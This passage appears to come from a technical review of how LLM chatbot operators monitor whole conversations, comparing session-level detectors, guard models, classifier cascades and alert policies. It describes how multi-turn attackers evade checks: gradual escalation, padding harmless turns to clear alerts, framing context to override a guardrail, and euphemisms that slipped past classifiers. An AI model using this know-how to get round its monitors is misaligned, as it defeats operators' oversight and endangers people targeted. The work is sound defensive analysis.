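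A detector with an AUROC below 0.5 is worse than useless in practice, because its alerts go mostly to innocent users. Neither adversarial training nor Deep CORAL fixes this for fragmentation, and the three columns differ much less than the rows do. A company worried about staff profiles should therefore not use a CRA-Net trained without such profiles.

### The length trap

Test data from outside CRA-Bench would be more convincing, but they can mislead in a different way. For *CoSafe*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) built 1,400 attack dialogues from single harmful prompts. Each dialogue has three turns, and the final question refers back to an earlier turn, for example by saying "a person with this condition" instead of naming the condition.

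Mishra and colleagues used a public collection of 1,800 sessions derived from this work. All 750 sessions with a positive label have three turns and all 1,050 with a negative label have one, so a program that only counts turns gets an AUROC of 1.0. The weighted sum's AUROC of 0.9999 is weak evidence that it works, because there is almost no drift to measure in a one-turn session.

Many of the negative sessions are also harmful, since they are direct attacks in a single message. That probably explains why GPT-4o-mini, the detector that read for harm, performed worst here despite its perfect score as a judge on CRA-Bench. It reached only 0.659 and flagged 91% of the negatives.

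Mishra and colleagues then replaced the negatives with 132 harmless three-turn chats from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. With the lengths matched, the weighted sum's AUROC fell to 0.083, meaning it ranked the harmful session above the harmless one in only about one pair in twelve. Ordinary users change the subject more in three turns than someone working towards a particular answer, so a signal that measures topic variety gives ordinary users higher scores.

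Operators can make the same mistake with their own data. If the harmful examples are long sessions written by a security team and the harmless ones are short help desk sessions, almost any monitor will look excellent. Operators can check for this in a few minutes by scoring the test set by turn count alone, and then by total words alone. If either score separates the two groups, they need different sessions to evaluate a monitor.

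### Transfer to attacks from another source

For their main outside test, Mishra and colleagues trained CRA-Net only on paraphrased CRA-Bench sessions and tested how well it could tell the 750 three-turn CoSafe attacks from 222 three-turn ShareGPT chats. They also ran two guard models on the same transcripts without extra training.

| Detector | AUROC | False alarms at 90% detection |
|---|---|---|
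| CRA-Net | 0.919 | 16.2% |
| CRA-Net DA | 0.929 | 15.3% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | 0.695 | 100% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.997 | 100% |

The Qwen3Guard row can't be right, because its AUROC is too high for a detector that flags every harmless session when it catches 90% of the harmful ones. In the best case for such a detector, just under 90% of the harmful sessions score above all the harmless ones, and the remaining 10% tie with them. AUROC counts a tie as half a win, so it can't exceed 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.95, or 0.90 without ties. At least one of the two figures is therefore wrong, and an operator can't tell from the table whether Qwen3Guard is nearly perfect or unusable at this detection rate.

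A second pair of figures fails the same check. On the test with 132 ShareGPT chats, CRA-Net has a reported AUROC of 0.992, but its false-alarm rate of 45% at 90% detection would limit the AUROC to about 0.977.

To make the 750 attacks, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 expand the prompts into dialogues, and edited by hand only the dialogues where GPT-4's safety mechanisms interfered. Mishra and colleagues nevertheless describe the attacks as human-written and the test as closing the gap between synthetic and real data. The test shows that CRA-Net can rank attacks from a different generator, but not how it handles attacks written by people.

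All the attacks come from one collection and all the harmless chats from another, so a detector can separate them by anything that differs between the collections, including reply length, which CRA-Net takes as an input. A fairer test would take harmful and harmless sessions from the same source.

A CoSafe dialogue puts its harmful question at the end, so a guard model that judges only the last message, using the earlier ones as context, has a good chance of catching it. The contractor session has no such question. A high CoSafe score is therefore better evidence that a guard model can resolve references to earlier messages than that it can detect harm that builds up over a conversation.

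*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes the MHJ collection, which contains 537 multi-turn attacks written by people and sorted by tactic. These are hard cases, as *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) reports that human attackers working over several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that stopped all but a few per cent of single-turn attacks. An operator who wants to know how well a monitor detects skilled human attackers would learn more from testing it on this collection than on another set of generated dialogues.

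### Written rules over event sequences

Rules are easier to inspect than a learned score, which is hard to challenge even when it is wrong. *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) converts each turn into a set of yes-or-no facts and raises an alarm when the facts form a forbidden pattern.

SpecGuard uses 15 facts. Six describe the user's message, such as that it states a harmful objective or asks the assistant to continue. Seven describe the reply, such as that it gives a procedure or effectively refuses. The other two describe the conversation so far. SpecGuard finds these facts with 52 text-matching patterns and six patterns that connect pieces of evidence, so it needs no trained model.

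Ten rules combine these facts. Four concern a single turn and six concern two consecutive turns. One of them, in the notation of temporal logic, is

F(harmful objective ∧ X(continuation ∧ Q)).

F means "at some point in the conversation" and X means "in the next turn". Q stands for a reply that gives substantive, specific help without refusing. The rule describes a user who states a harmful aim, asks the assistant to continue in the next turn and gets such help.

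The software turns this rule into a machine with three states:

1. It waits for a turn with a harmful objective.
2. When it finds one, it checks the next turn for a request to continue and a reply that satisfies Q.
3. If both are there, it raises an alarm and stays in that state. Otherwise it goes back to waiting, unless the new turn states a harmful objective again, in which case it checks the turn after that.

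A reviewer who opens the alarm sees the rule, the turns and the matching text. SpecGuard can also hold back a draft reply until it has checked the rules, which can keep the user from seeing the reply that completes the pattern.

Li and colleagues tested the same ten rules on 10,075 dialogues from two benchmarks, one of which has a Chinese and an English half.

| Test set | Dialogues | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
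|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 3,602 | 98.4% | 2.8% |
| SafeDialBench, English | 3,639 | 96.9% | 10.7% |
| SafeMTData | 2,834 | 90.7% | 3.6% |

Four guard models did much worse. GuardReasoner, for instance, caught between 47.5% and 62.7% of the harmful dialogues. However, Li and colleagues gave each guard model one turn at a time and counted a dialogue as flagged if the model flagged any turn. The comparison supports session-level monitoring in general, but it can't show that written rules beat a guard model given the whole transcript.

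The cross-turn rules also add relatively few detections. On the English dialogues they added 172 detections to a total of about 1,940, along with 14 false alarms. On the Chinese dialogues they added only 25 detections. Most of the harmful dialogues in these benchmarks contain at least one turn that can trigger a single-turn rule, although such a rule may also use a fact about the earlier conversation.

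SpecGuard's published rules would probably pass the contractor session, because the employee never states a harmful aim and no reply gives a harmful procedure. An operator would have to write new facts, such as "the reply gives a named person's location" and "the reply gives that person's schedule". A rule that connects these facts only across adjacent turns would fail if the employee asked about the canteen between the two requests. The rule needs a fact about the history, "the system has already disclosed her location". This is effectively the disclosure record from the weighted sum, without the denominator that causes problems there.

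The proofs in SpecGuard cover the step from facts to alarms, but not the step from text to facts. That earlier step depends on patterns, which a user can evade by phrasing things in an unexpected way. The patterns exist only for English and Chinese.

### Monitors that learn when to intervene

To be of much use, a monitor has to raise the alarm before the harmful answer reaches the user, but raising it at the first question would make the assistant unbearable to use. Three projects train a monitor to act during the conversation, and they differ mainly in whether it blocks a reply, guides the model or adds a warning.

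**TurnGate** looks for the turn at which the conversation becomes sufficient for harm. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, define this closure turn as

t* = min { t : Suff(xₜ, g) = 1 }.

Here xₜ is the conversation so far, including the new message and the assistant's draft reply, and g is the harmful objective. Suff equals 1 if the information in xₜ would let a capable person achieve g. If Suff never equals 1, t* is infinite. If the employee wants to ambush the contractor, t* is 4, because the fourth answer tells him when she arrives.

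TurnGate checks the assistant's draft reply before the user sees it and either passes or blocks it. The draft matters because the same question can get a harmless answer ("please ask her directly") or one that gives the actual hours. A monitor that sees only the questions has to treat both cases alike.

Training rewards the monitor for blocking exactly at turn t* and for leaving harmless conversations alone. It penalises late blocks, missed attacks and blocks in harmless conversations. The penalty for blocking a harmful conversation too early is multiplied by 1 − φ, where φ rises as the block gets closer to t*. If t* = 4 and the monitor blocks at turn 3, the linear version (φ = 3/4) applies a quarter of the full penalty, and the quadratic version (φ = 9/16) applies about 44%.

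To get training data with known closure turns, Shen and colleagues had an automated attacker explore different lines of questioning in chemistry and cybersecurity. The attacker stopped when an evaluator found the collected answers sufficient. The researchers paired these attacks with harmless conversations that use the same technical vocabulary. They trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on the resulting 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless dialogues. They report better detection and fewer needless refusals than with monitors that ignore the draft reply.

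The 16,000 dialogues come from only 800 starting requests, 20 for each, so they are less varied than 16,000 unrelated dialogues would be. The definition of t* also depends on an objective that the researchers know but a real operator does not, so a company would have to decide for itself which combinations of facts count as sufficient.

**TrajSafe** guides the assistant instead of only passing or blocking its reply. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) presents it as a 3-billion-parameter model trained to read the conversation before each reply. It can stay silent or tell the assistant to ask what the user intends, leave out certain details, steer towards a related safe goal, or refuse. For the employee, it could reasonably have the assistant ask why he needs her hours.

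The training reward is

R = (1 − λ)(1 − h) + λs, with λ = 0.5,

where h is the harmfulness of the final conversation and s rewards restraint. In a harmful conversation, s is 1 for one or two interventions, drops by 0.3 for each further one and is 0 if the monitor stays silent. In a harmless conversation, s is 1 only if the monitor never intervenes. A single intervention in a harmless four-turn conversation cuts s to 0.3 × 3/4, or 0.225. These numbers teach the monitor to speak rarely.

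Guo and colleagues tested it on 132 harmful and 146 harmless scenarios, with a language model simulating the user. With Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) as the assistant, the share of harmful conversations that produced harmful content fell from 86.4% to 9.9%. The share of harmless conversations with a needless refusal rose from 8.9% to 11.6%, an increase of four conversations. With GPT-5-mini as the assistant, harmful content fell from 14.4% to 0.8% of harmful conversations, while needless refusals rose from 12.3% to 15.1% of harmless ones.

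The same process produced the training and test scenarios. On tasks from AgentHarm, a separate benchmark, TrajSafe still reduced harmful results with Llama 3.1 from 73.1% to 15.4%. This is encouraging, but the users in those tasks were also simulated.

When **STREAM** detects a risk, it adds a written warning to the user's message and leaves the response to the assistant. Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 2,177 attack dialogues for *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues*. Human annotators who knew the attacker's goal labelled every turn for intent, category and severity. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote explanations for the labels, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to produce similar reasoning and warnings.

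With GPT-4.1 as the assistant, STREAM reduced the average success rate of three automated attacks from 83.3% to 40.7%. The abstract reports this drop of about 43 percentage points as a relative reduction of 51.2%. The effect varied widely by attack, with success falling from 88% to 18% for Crescendo, which escalates step by step, but only from 100% to 90% for X-Teaming, which adapts its plan as it goes.

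Kuo and colleagues do not give a false-alarm rate on harmless conversations, but they measured side effects with two standard tests, one of general knowledge and one of school mathematics. With STREAM, GPT-4.1's score on the knowledge test dropped from 91.3% to 87.2%, more than with any of the five other moderators they tried. The STREAM model is instructed to issue a warning whenever it is in doubt, so needless warnings are a plausible cause of the drop. An operator should measure how often STREAM gives needless warnings before using it.

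### Why not give a guard model the whole transcript?

Before training a monitor, an operator should consider passing the full conversation to an existing guard model. This is simpler, and a purpose-built monitor is hard to justify if it ranks sessions less well than a model that is free to download. On the five-family version of CRA-Bench, Llama Guard 3 reached an AUROC of 0.996 and Qwen3Guard 0.992, with no training on those sessions. Qwen3Guard also ranked the CoSafe attacks better than CRA-Net did, if its AUROC of 0.997 is correct.

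Mishra and colleagues accept that Qwen3Guard ranks better, but they defend CRA-Net because it gives a score at every turn, an operator can trace an alert to named signals, and a company can fine-tune it on private data.

These arguments are not equally strong. A guard model can also give a verdict at every turn if the operator reruns it on the growing transcript. That takes more computing time, so the advantage is lower compute use and faster verdicts. Private fine-tuning is an advantage over an outside service, but not over Qwen3Guard, which has open weights and can be run and fine-tuned on a company's own machines.

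Traceable alerts are a better reason to choose CRA-Net. A guard model may name a category such as "privacy", while CRA-Net can show that disclosures about one person rose at the third and fourth turns. But the explanation is only as good as the signals, and the refusal signal has not yet been shown to measure refusals. To explain alerts, an operator could also use a guard model for detection and keep the disclosure record alongside it.

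Results from live conversations give a stronger reason for caution about guard models. Guo and colleagues gave three of them the full history at every turn and warned the assistant whenever a guard model flagged something. With Llama 3.1 as the assistant, the results were:

| Defence | Harmful conversations with harmful content | Harmless conversations with a needless refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 8.9% |
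| Llama Guard 3, checking messages and replies | 53.0% | 23.3% |
| Llama Guard 4, checking messages and replies | 51.5% | 31.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, checking messages | 29.6% | 55.5% |
| TrajSafe | 9.9% | 11.6% |

In the STREAM experiments, too, guard models that received whole dialogues left the attacks on GPT-4.1 with average success rates between 66% and 78%.

Neither result contradicts the good rankings on CRA-Bench, because these experiments test both whether the guard model detects a problem and whether the assistant then acts on the warning. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 76% of the turns in harmful conversations, yet the assistant still produced harmful content in almost 30% of those conversations. Much of that failure comes from how the assistant responded to the flag. The needless refusals reflect worse on the guard models, since they show that the models also flagged a fair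 number of harmless conversations.

Using a general language model as a judge deserves more attention than Mishra and colleagues give it. They estimate that GPT-4o-mini costs about $0.0003 per session and conclude that it is impractical at moderate scale. At that price, a million sessions cost about $300. Rescoring each eight-turn session after every turn would cost about 4.5 times as much, or roughly $1,350. For many companies, the greater problem is sending transcripts to an outside provider, which they can avoid by running a model on their own servers.

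The judge's main advantage is that an operator can write the company's policy into its prompt. A guard model with fixed categories is unlikely to have one for "assembling a colleague's movements". A judge can be told to look for that, as can a guard model that accepts a written policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard. The judge's perfect score on CRA-Bench is weak evidence that it would do this well, because the benchmark's harmless twins concern famous historical figures and its harmful sessions concern private people. A useful test would check whether the judge can distinguish the contractor session from ordinary staff questions.

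No detector can determine from the text alone why the employee is asking, so the operator has to specify in the policy which combinations of facts nobody should get without a further check. Even a simple detector can then catch many of those combinations.

### A rule for choosing

Start with a model that reads the full transcript, and add other parts only for a need that it fails to meet. In practice, that means running an open guard model and a general model with the company's own policy on the same labelled sessions, then keeping whichever catches more at a false-alarm rate the company can accept. The labelled sessions should include harmless twins from the same source and of the same length. Some needs call for a different detector:

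- If the harm is a known combination of facts, such as a person's location and schedule, use a written rule or a disclosure record for each person. It is cheaper than a language model and its alarms are easier to check.
- If a harmful answer must never reach the user, use a monitor that reads the draft reply, as TurnGate and SpecGuard do.
- If most suspicious users are likely to have a good reason, use a monitor like TrajSafe that can have the assistant ask a question before it refuses.
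- If privacy rules or costs prevent a second model from reading every conversation, train a small sequence model like CRA-Net, but only with labelled examples of each type of harm that it has to catch.

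## Combining the two layers into one decision

An operator who runs both layers gets two verdicts on every turn, and they can disagree. In the contractor session, the turn-level guardrail passes all four questions but the monitor raises an alert, so the software has to decide whether to give the employee the fourth answer. Mishra and colleagues say only that an operator can combine the monitor's signal with existing allow-or-deny decisions. There are four main ways to do this, and one system can use several.

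### Letting either layer stop the turn

The simplest rule is to block a turn when either the guardrail's score or the monitor's score crosses its threshold. Each layer keeps its own settings, so a company can test or replace one without changing the other. If the monitor fails, the guardrail still protects users as it did before the monitor was added.

The monitor can hold back the contractor's hours only if it scores the draft reply, as TurnGate does, rather than the finished turn, as in the reference procedure.

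However, the false alarms of both layers add up. Blocking only when both layers raise an alarm would avoid that, but it would never stop the contractor session, because the guardrail flags none of its turns.

### Lowering the turn threshold

A high session score can also make the guardrail stricter. Suppose the guardrail normally blocks messages that score at least 0.8, and the operator lowers that threshold to 0.5 when the session score is high. A message that scores 0.6 passes in an ordinary chat but is blocked after ten turns of pressure on the model to drop its refusals. This adds no delay for the user, because the threshold for each message depends on the session score from the previous turn. A user whom the monitor flags by mistake will notice only if a later message scores between 0.5 and 0.8.

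This rule doesn't help in the contractor's case, because every question about her gets a score of 0.15 or lower. It suits attacks whose final request is somewhat suspicious by itself.

It also requires a guardrail whose scores reflect how severe the content is, but many guard models learn only to separate safe from unsafe. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on 4,000 examples that annotators had sorted into five severity levels, with separate thresholds tuned for strict, moderate and loose policies. Even so, on user prompts, Qwen3Guard's F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, was 19.2% lower under its worst policy than under its best.

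Ding and colleagues trained a model, FlexGuard, to rate severity from 0 to 100, and suggest thresholds of 20 for a strict policy, 40 for a moderate one and 60 for a loose one. An operator could start at 60 and drop to 40 during an alert. The three settings are meant for platforms with different rules, so the operator would need to test switching between them within a conversation.

### Passing suspicious cases to a stronger model

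A cascade runs a low-compute check on everything and a higher-compute check only on what the first one flags. The best-documented example protects Anthropic's Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) starts from a system that checked prompts and replies separately. Attackers got past it by having the model call dangerous reagents "food flavorings", which made the reply look harmless when checked without the prompt.

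The researchers replaced the two classifiers with one "exchange classifier", which judges each part of a reply in the context of the conversation while the model is still writing. This caught more attacks but used 50% more compute. They then added a smaller classifier that screens traffic first and sends about 10% of it to the exchange classifier.

In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, which applies a simple formula to numbers the chatbot already computes as it writes, so it adds almost no computation. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the final score is a weighted sum of both outputs.

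| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Share of live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompts and replies | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The last refusal rate, 0.05%, comes from a month of live traffic in shadow mode, in which the system recorded its decisions without acting on them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the rate was 0.38% for the first published version, and that the extra computation fell from 23.7% to about 1%.

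The comparison with 0.38% makes the cascade look better at avoiding refusals than it is. In the table, the older design refuses 0.073% of queries, and both intermediate systems refuse slightly fewer than the final one. The final design mainly saves money. It also has the lowest vulnerability rate, but that rate is based on one successful attack in about 198,000 attempts.

The cascade explains only part of the savings. The two-stage system uses 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier alone, but a factor of three comes from updating the larger classifier. Adding the small classifier in front therefore reduced compute by a factor of about 1.8. The small classifier still used 77% of the remaining compute, which is why replacing it with a probe helped so much.

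A cascade can tolerate many false alarms in its first check, because a flagged exchange goes to a larger classifier instead of being refused. But the larger classifier never receives what the first check misses, so a company can't use its turn-level guardrail as the first check for accumulated risk. In the contractor session, every turn passes the guardrail, so nothing would reach the larger classifier.

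The low-compute check has to keep track of the session, as a disclosure record or a small sequence model does. A guard model or a general model can then read the full transcript. *SafeDream* describes a useful grey zone just below the alarm level, where the system looks more closely before it decides. Anthropic's probe can draw on the whole conversation because the chatbot's internal numbers depend on all the text so far. But building such a probe requires access to the inside of the model, which companies that rent a model over the internet usually don't have.

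### Feeding the turn score into the session score

The monitor can also take the guardrail's score as an input, as in CRA-Net. The score preserves information that a yes-or-no verdict discards. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.8 treats a message scored 0.7 the same as one scored 0.1, but a monitor that receives the scores can detect that three of the last five messages came close to the threshold.

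In Corll's example, four turns that score 0, 0, 0 and 0.3 get a session score of 0.41 and pass. Four turns that score 0, 0.3, 0 and 0.5, with two different suspicious patterns, get 0.875, which is enough to block the conversation even though no single turn comes near 0.8.

The drawback is that the monitor misses what the turn scores miss, which is why Corll's formula misses the contractor session. Mishra and colleagues tested versions of CRA-Net without some of its other inputs, but not one without the guardrail's score, so the score's contribution is unknown. The guardrail must also be able to block messages on its own, so that it can stop openly harmful first messages.

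Most companies can sensibly start by combining two of these rules. The guardrail blocks as before, and the monitor sends suspicious sessions to a model that reads the transcript and decides whether to respond. If the guardrail's scores are good enough, the operator can also lower the turn threshold during alerts.

### When context may clear a message

A security trainer asks the office assistant for a sample phishing email. The per-message guardrail blocks the request, although the previous ten turns were about slides for next week's staff training. Those turns could seem like a good reason to let the conversation-level monitor override the block.

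The user writes most of the context, so someone who wants a phishing email for a real attack can spend ten turns on slides first and use the session layer to get around the guardrail. A low session score is weak evidence of good intent, because gradual attacks start harmlessly.

It is safer to give the guardrail the conversation and let it make one judgement. Anthropic's exchange classifier missed fewer attacks than the older pair of classifiers and refused fewer live queries. The comparison isn't clean, because the two systems protected different Claude models and the exchange classifier used a larger model to check replies. Still, the results suggest that a classifier can make fewer errors of both kinds when it uses context to work out what a reply means.

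An operator who wants an override should base it on a record that the user can't change from the chat, such as the trainer's role in the staff directory. The override should apply only to policies where the user's purpose can make a request acceptable. For example, a job title can justify a sample phishing email, but not instructions for making a nerve agent.

In *CivicShield*, Patil (2026) simulated a milder kind of clearance for government chatbots. When a message triggers only the filter that analyzes meaning, the system answers it but marks the conversation for review. It blocks the message if there is further evidence, such as a second suspicious turn or a high risk score for the conversation. This reduced false alarms from 13.8% to 2.9%. The tradeoff was that the system blocked only 29.3% of the harmful test cases, though it flagged 72.9%.

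All of the improvement came from single-message tests. On 150 harmless multi-turn conversations, the false-alarm rate stayed at 14.0%. Most of those alarms came from a detector of unusual conversations, and the rule applies only to flags from the message filter. Session-level alarms therefore need their own second check.

### How many alerts the two layers produce

False alarms add up over a session even with a single layer. If a guardrail wrongly flags 0.5% of messages and its errors are independent, it raises at least one false alarm in 1 − 0.995²⁰, or 9.5%, of 20-turn sessions. To lower that share to 2%, it could wrongly flag only about 0.1% of messages. In practice errors cluster, because someone whose job involves weapons or medicine sets off the guardrail repeatedly. Clustering lowers the share of affected sessions but makes the chatbot very frustrating for those users.

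Suppose a company has 100,000 sessions a day, of which 100 are harmful. The turn layer catches 60 of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. The session layer catches half of the remaining 40 and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless sessions. We assume that the two layers never flag the same harmless session.

| Layer | Harmful sessions caught | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
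| Turn layer | 60 | 1,998 | 2.9% |
| Session layer, in addition | 20 | 999 | 2.0% |
| Both together | 80 | 2,997 | 2.6% |
| Session layer, after a second judge | 18 | 50 | 26% |

The session layer increases catches by a third but adds 50 false alerts for each extra catch. At five minutes per alert, reviewing its 1,019 daily alerts would take 85 hours.

The last row adds a second judge, a language model that reads only the transcripts that the session layer flags. If it confirms 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless ones, reviewers would be left with 18 harmful transcripts and 50 false alerts, which they could get through in under six hours. At GPT-4o-mini's $0.0003 per session, the judge would cost about 30 cents a day.

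Lowering the turn threshold also avoids disrupting most of the 999 users whom the session layer flags by mistake. If the lower threshold raises the guardrail's false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.5% of messages, and each session has ten turns left, about 49 of the 999 users would have a message blocked, compared with 10 at the normal threshold.

### Why correlated errors shrink the gain

These figures assume that the session layer does as well on sessions the guardrail missed as on others, and that the judge's error rates don't change on sessions that already look suspicious. Both assumptions are optimistic. When one detector misclassifies a session, the next often does too, because both read the same text and may have been trained on similar examples.

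For two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share of harmful inputs that get past both as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With ρ = 0, the miss rates simply multiply. In the example, the guardrail misses 40% of harmful sessions. If the session layer misses 50% independently, both miss 20 of the 100. With ρ = 0.43, both miss about 30, and the session layer adds only about 10 catches instead of 20.

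A correlation of 0.43 is realistic for two similar detectors. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this median correlation between pairs of language-model judges. The test covered 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, including 560 that a safe system should block. When human review counted as a catch, two judges each missed 10.5% of those 560 actions, and 5.2% got past both, almost five times the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. A set of written rules missed 13.4% and a judge missed 10.5%, but only 1.3% got past both, about the rate expected for independent misses.

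Combining different kinds of detector therefore seems to work better than combining two similar ones. Cunningham and colleagues likewise found that an outside classifier worked better when combined with their probe than with a second outside classifier. The probe's scores also agreed less with an outside classifier's than two outside classifiers' scores agreed with each other. For the contractor, this is a reason to pair a guard model with a disclosure record instead of a second guard model.

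A detector's accuracy alone is a poor guide to what it adds to a combination. Yang added a package for cloud services to the written rules, which lowered their miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% when only a firm block counted as a catch. But the package caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of the actions but caught a few that the judges let through.

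Yang tested single actions, without an attacker who adapted to the defences. Pairing rules with a judge also lost much of its advantage on a set of actions that were difficult for every layer. The results support mixing detectors, but they don't show how closely a guardrail would correlate with a session-level monitor.

The second judge has a similar problem with false alarms. Its 5% false-alarm rate would normally come from a test on ordinary sessions, but here it reads 999 sessions that the monitor has already flagged. If it wrongly confirms 30% of them, it leaves 300 false alerts, and precision falls from 26% to about 6%. The operator should measure the judge's false-alarm rate on flagged sessions.

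### Responding in steps

With precision this low, an alert can't justify a harsh response to every user. Mishra and colleagues propose four steps, which become more severe if the risk persists:

1. Ask for clarification. The assistant asks the employee why he needs the contractor's hours and holds back the answer until he replies. An honest user loses a few seconds. A dishonest one can lie, but he has to commit himself to a story that a reviewer can check.
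2. Add confirmation or authentication. The employee may have to log in again or get approval. A login proves only who he is, which isn't in doubt here. Approval from the contractor or her manager would address the real question.
3. Switch to a stricter model or narrower access. The assistant could go on helping with the project but lose access to individual calendars.
4. End the session and save a record for review.

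Ending the session offers limited protection because the employee can open a new chat. *Magnet* (2026) notes that defences tied to a single conversation discard their history when this happens. A company that relies on ending sessions therefore needs a record tied to the user's account, with clear limits on how long it keeps that record.

The right step also depends on the stakes. Withholding an address for a minute does little harm, but releasing it can't be undone, so the assistant should withhold sensitive answers from the first step onwards. An agent needs to be able to allow, confirm, revise or block each action, while a tutor can steer a student back to the exercise.

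Mishra and colleagues did not test their four steps. The closest evidence is TrajSafe's success in the simulated conversations of Guo and colleagues.

### Holding an alert

Session scores fluctuate. If the alarm level is 0.60 and the score runs 0.62, 0.57, 0.61 and 0.58, a simple threshold switches the restrictions on or off at every turn. A user who notices this can put a harmless question before each risky one.

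Mishra and colleagues therefore recommend clearing an alert only after risk has stayed low for some time, and treating repeated scores just below the threshold as a risk in themselves. An operator might raise the alert at a risk score of 0.60 and clear it only after five turns in a row below 0.40. In Patil's simulation, trust is also slower to regain than to lose. Each user has a trust level from 0 to 4, which falls by 2 when the system detects manipulation and recovers by 0.5 with each harmless turn, so one detection takes four harmless turns to undo.

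A patient attacker can easily wait out an alert by sending four harmless turns, so not every alert should expire with time alone. Weakening refusals may no longer be a problem once the conversation has moved on. But the employee will still remember which building the contractor works in, so an alert about disclosures should last until the session ends or someone clears it. Longer alerts do more harm to users whom the monitor flagged by mistake, so those users need a quick way to explain the request or reach a reviewer.

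### Decision certificates

A reviewer who opens an alert needs to know why the monitor raised it. Mishra and colleagues propose a "decision certificate", a structured record that describes in general terms which signals contributed most and which parts of the conversation were involved. It leaves out the thresholds and signal definitions because an attacker could use them to avoid triggering an alert. The software builds the certificate from the monitor's own records rather than asking a language model to write an explanation, which might sound convincing without matching the monitor's calculation.

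Their worked example doesn't quite follow this advice, because it includes the exact score, 0.61, next to a label for the warning band. Anyone who collects several such certificates can infer that the band starts no higher than the lowest score among them.

The example also divides the score into 0.28 for drift, 0.22 for disclosures and 0.11 for refusals, but these parts are easy to misread. A steady refusal rate already contributes 0.10, so the 0.11 for refusals is almost no evidence. A drift contribution of 0.28 would require a raw S₁ of 1.6, far above what a change of topic produces. Reviewers would learn more from seeing how much each signal has changed since the session began.

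For the contractor session, a useful certificate would contain:

- the session identifier and the version of the policy;
- the signal that rose, and when ("disclosures about one person, turns 3 and 4");
- the kinds of facts involved ("location, schedule"), without the facts themselves;
- the response that the system chose.

Exact scores and thresholds can stay in a restricted log, where an authorised engineer can look them up by session and policy version. The employee needs only a short message saying that the conversation has collected personal details about a colleague, and a way to explain why.

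### The missing test

No published result shows how much a session-level monitor adds to a per-message guardrail. Mishra and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard on full transcripts, so those results compare different ways of judging a whole session. Their turn-only baselines use the highest drift score of any turn, which is not how a content filter works. They do not report running an ordinary guardrail on each message of their test sessions, either alone or with the monitor, so it is unknown how many of the harmful sessions an ordinary filter would have stopped.

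Corll switched off the single-message filter during testing, after at first blaming the multi-turn score for false alarms that the filter had caused. This was a sensible way to isolate the score, but the test does not show how the two work together.

In Patil's simulation, the filter that reads for meaning was the only layer to catch 43.6% of the 716 harmful cases, while the layer that tracks the conversation was the only one to catch 0.3%. The 0.3% is weak evidence against conversation-level monitoring, because most of the cases were single messages and the filter itself looks at drift across turns. The filter missed 16 of the 70 gradual attacks, and the two conversation-level detectors caught all 16. Few of these count as catches by a single layer, because both detectors usually found the same session. Patil wrote the attacks and built some correlation between the layers into the simulation,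 so neither result settles how much conversation-level monitoring adds to the filter.

A proper test would sort the same harmful sessions by which layer catches them. With the numbers from the earlier example and independent errors, 100 harmful sessions would divide like this:

| | Session layer raises an alert | No alert from the session layer |
|---|---|---|
| Turn layer raises an alert | Caught by both: 30 | Caught by the turn layer only: 30 |
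| No alert from the turn layer | Caught by the session layer only: 20 | Caught by neither: 20 |

The bottom-left cell shows what the company gains from the monitor. With a correlation of 0.43, the number in that cell would fall to about 10, although each layer's detection rate would stay the same. A second table for harmless sessions would show how many false alerts the monitor adds.

An operator can fill in both tables in five steps:

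1. Collect harmful and harmless sessions that nobody used to tune either layer. With 100 harmful sessions, a result of 20 in the bottom-left cell has a margin of error of about 8 either way. With 250, the margin for the same share is about 5 percentage points.
2. Run the guardrail on each message and reply with its live settings, and record its verdicts without blocking anything.
3. Run the monitor on the same sessions and record the turn of its first alert.
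4. Decide beforehand what counts as a catch. An alert after the harmful answer should not count, and warnings need a separate column. In Yang's study, whether a referral to a human reviewer counted as a catch reversed five conclusions.
5. Lower the guardrail's threshold until it alone raises as many false alerts as both layers together, and count its catches again. If it then catches as many harmful sessions, the company doesn't need the monitor.

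Even with these steps, recorded sessions can't show how a block would change what the user writes next, or how the monitor would score a history that includes the new refusal. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that a complete set of defences refused noticeably more harmless requests than they had estimated from testing each defence separately. The operator should also have testers try the combined system in new conversations, where they can rephrase a request after a refusal.

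## Company assistants that answer from internal documents

Most office assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches the company's documents for passages that match the question and adds the best few to the model's prompt. The model then answers from those passages. Per-message guardrails and conversation-level monitors can check different things at each stage.

| Stage | Turn-level guardrail | Session-level monitor |
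|---|---|---|
| Question | Is this request acceptable? | Whom does the user keep asking about? |
| Search | Nothing to judge yet (access rights decide what the search may return) | Which collections does the user return to? |
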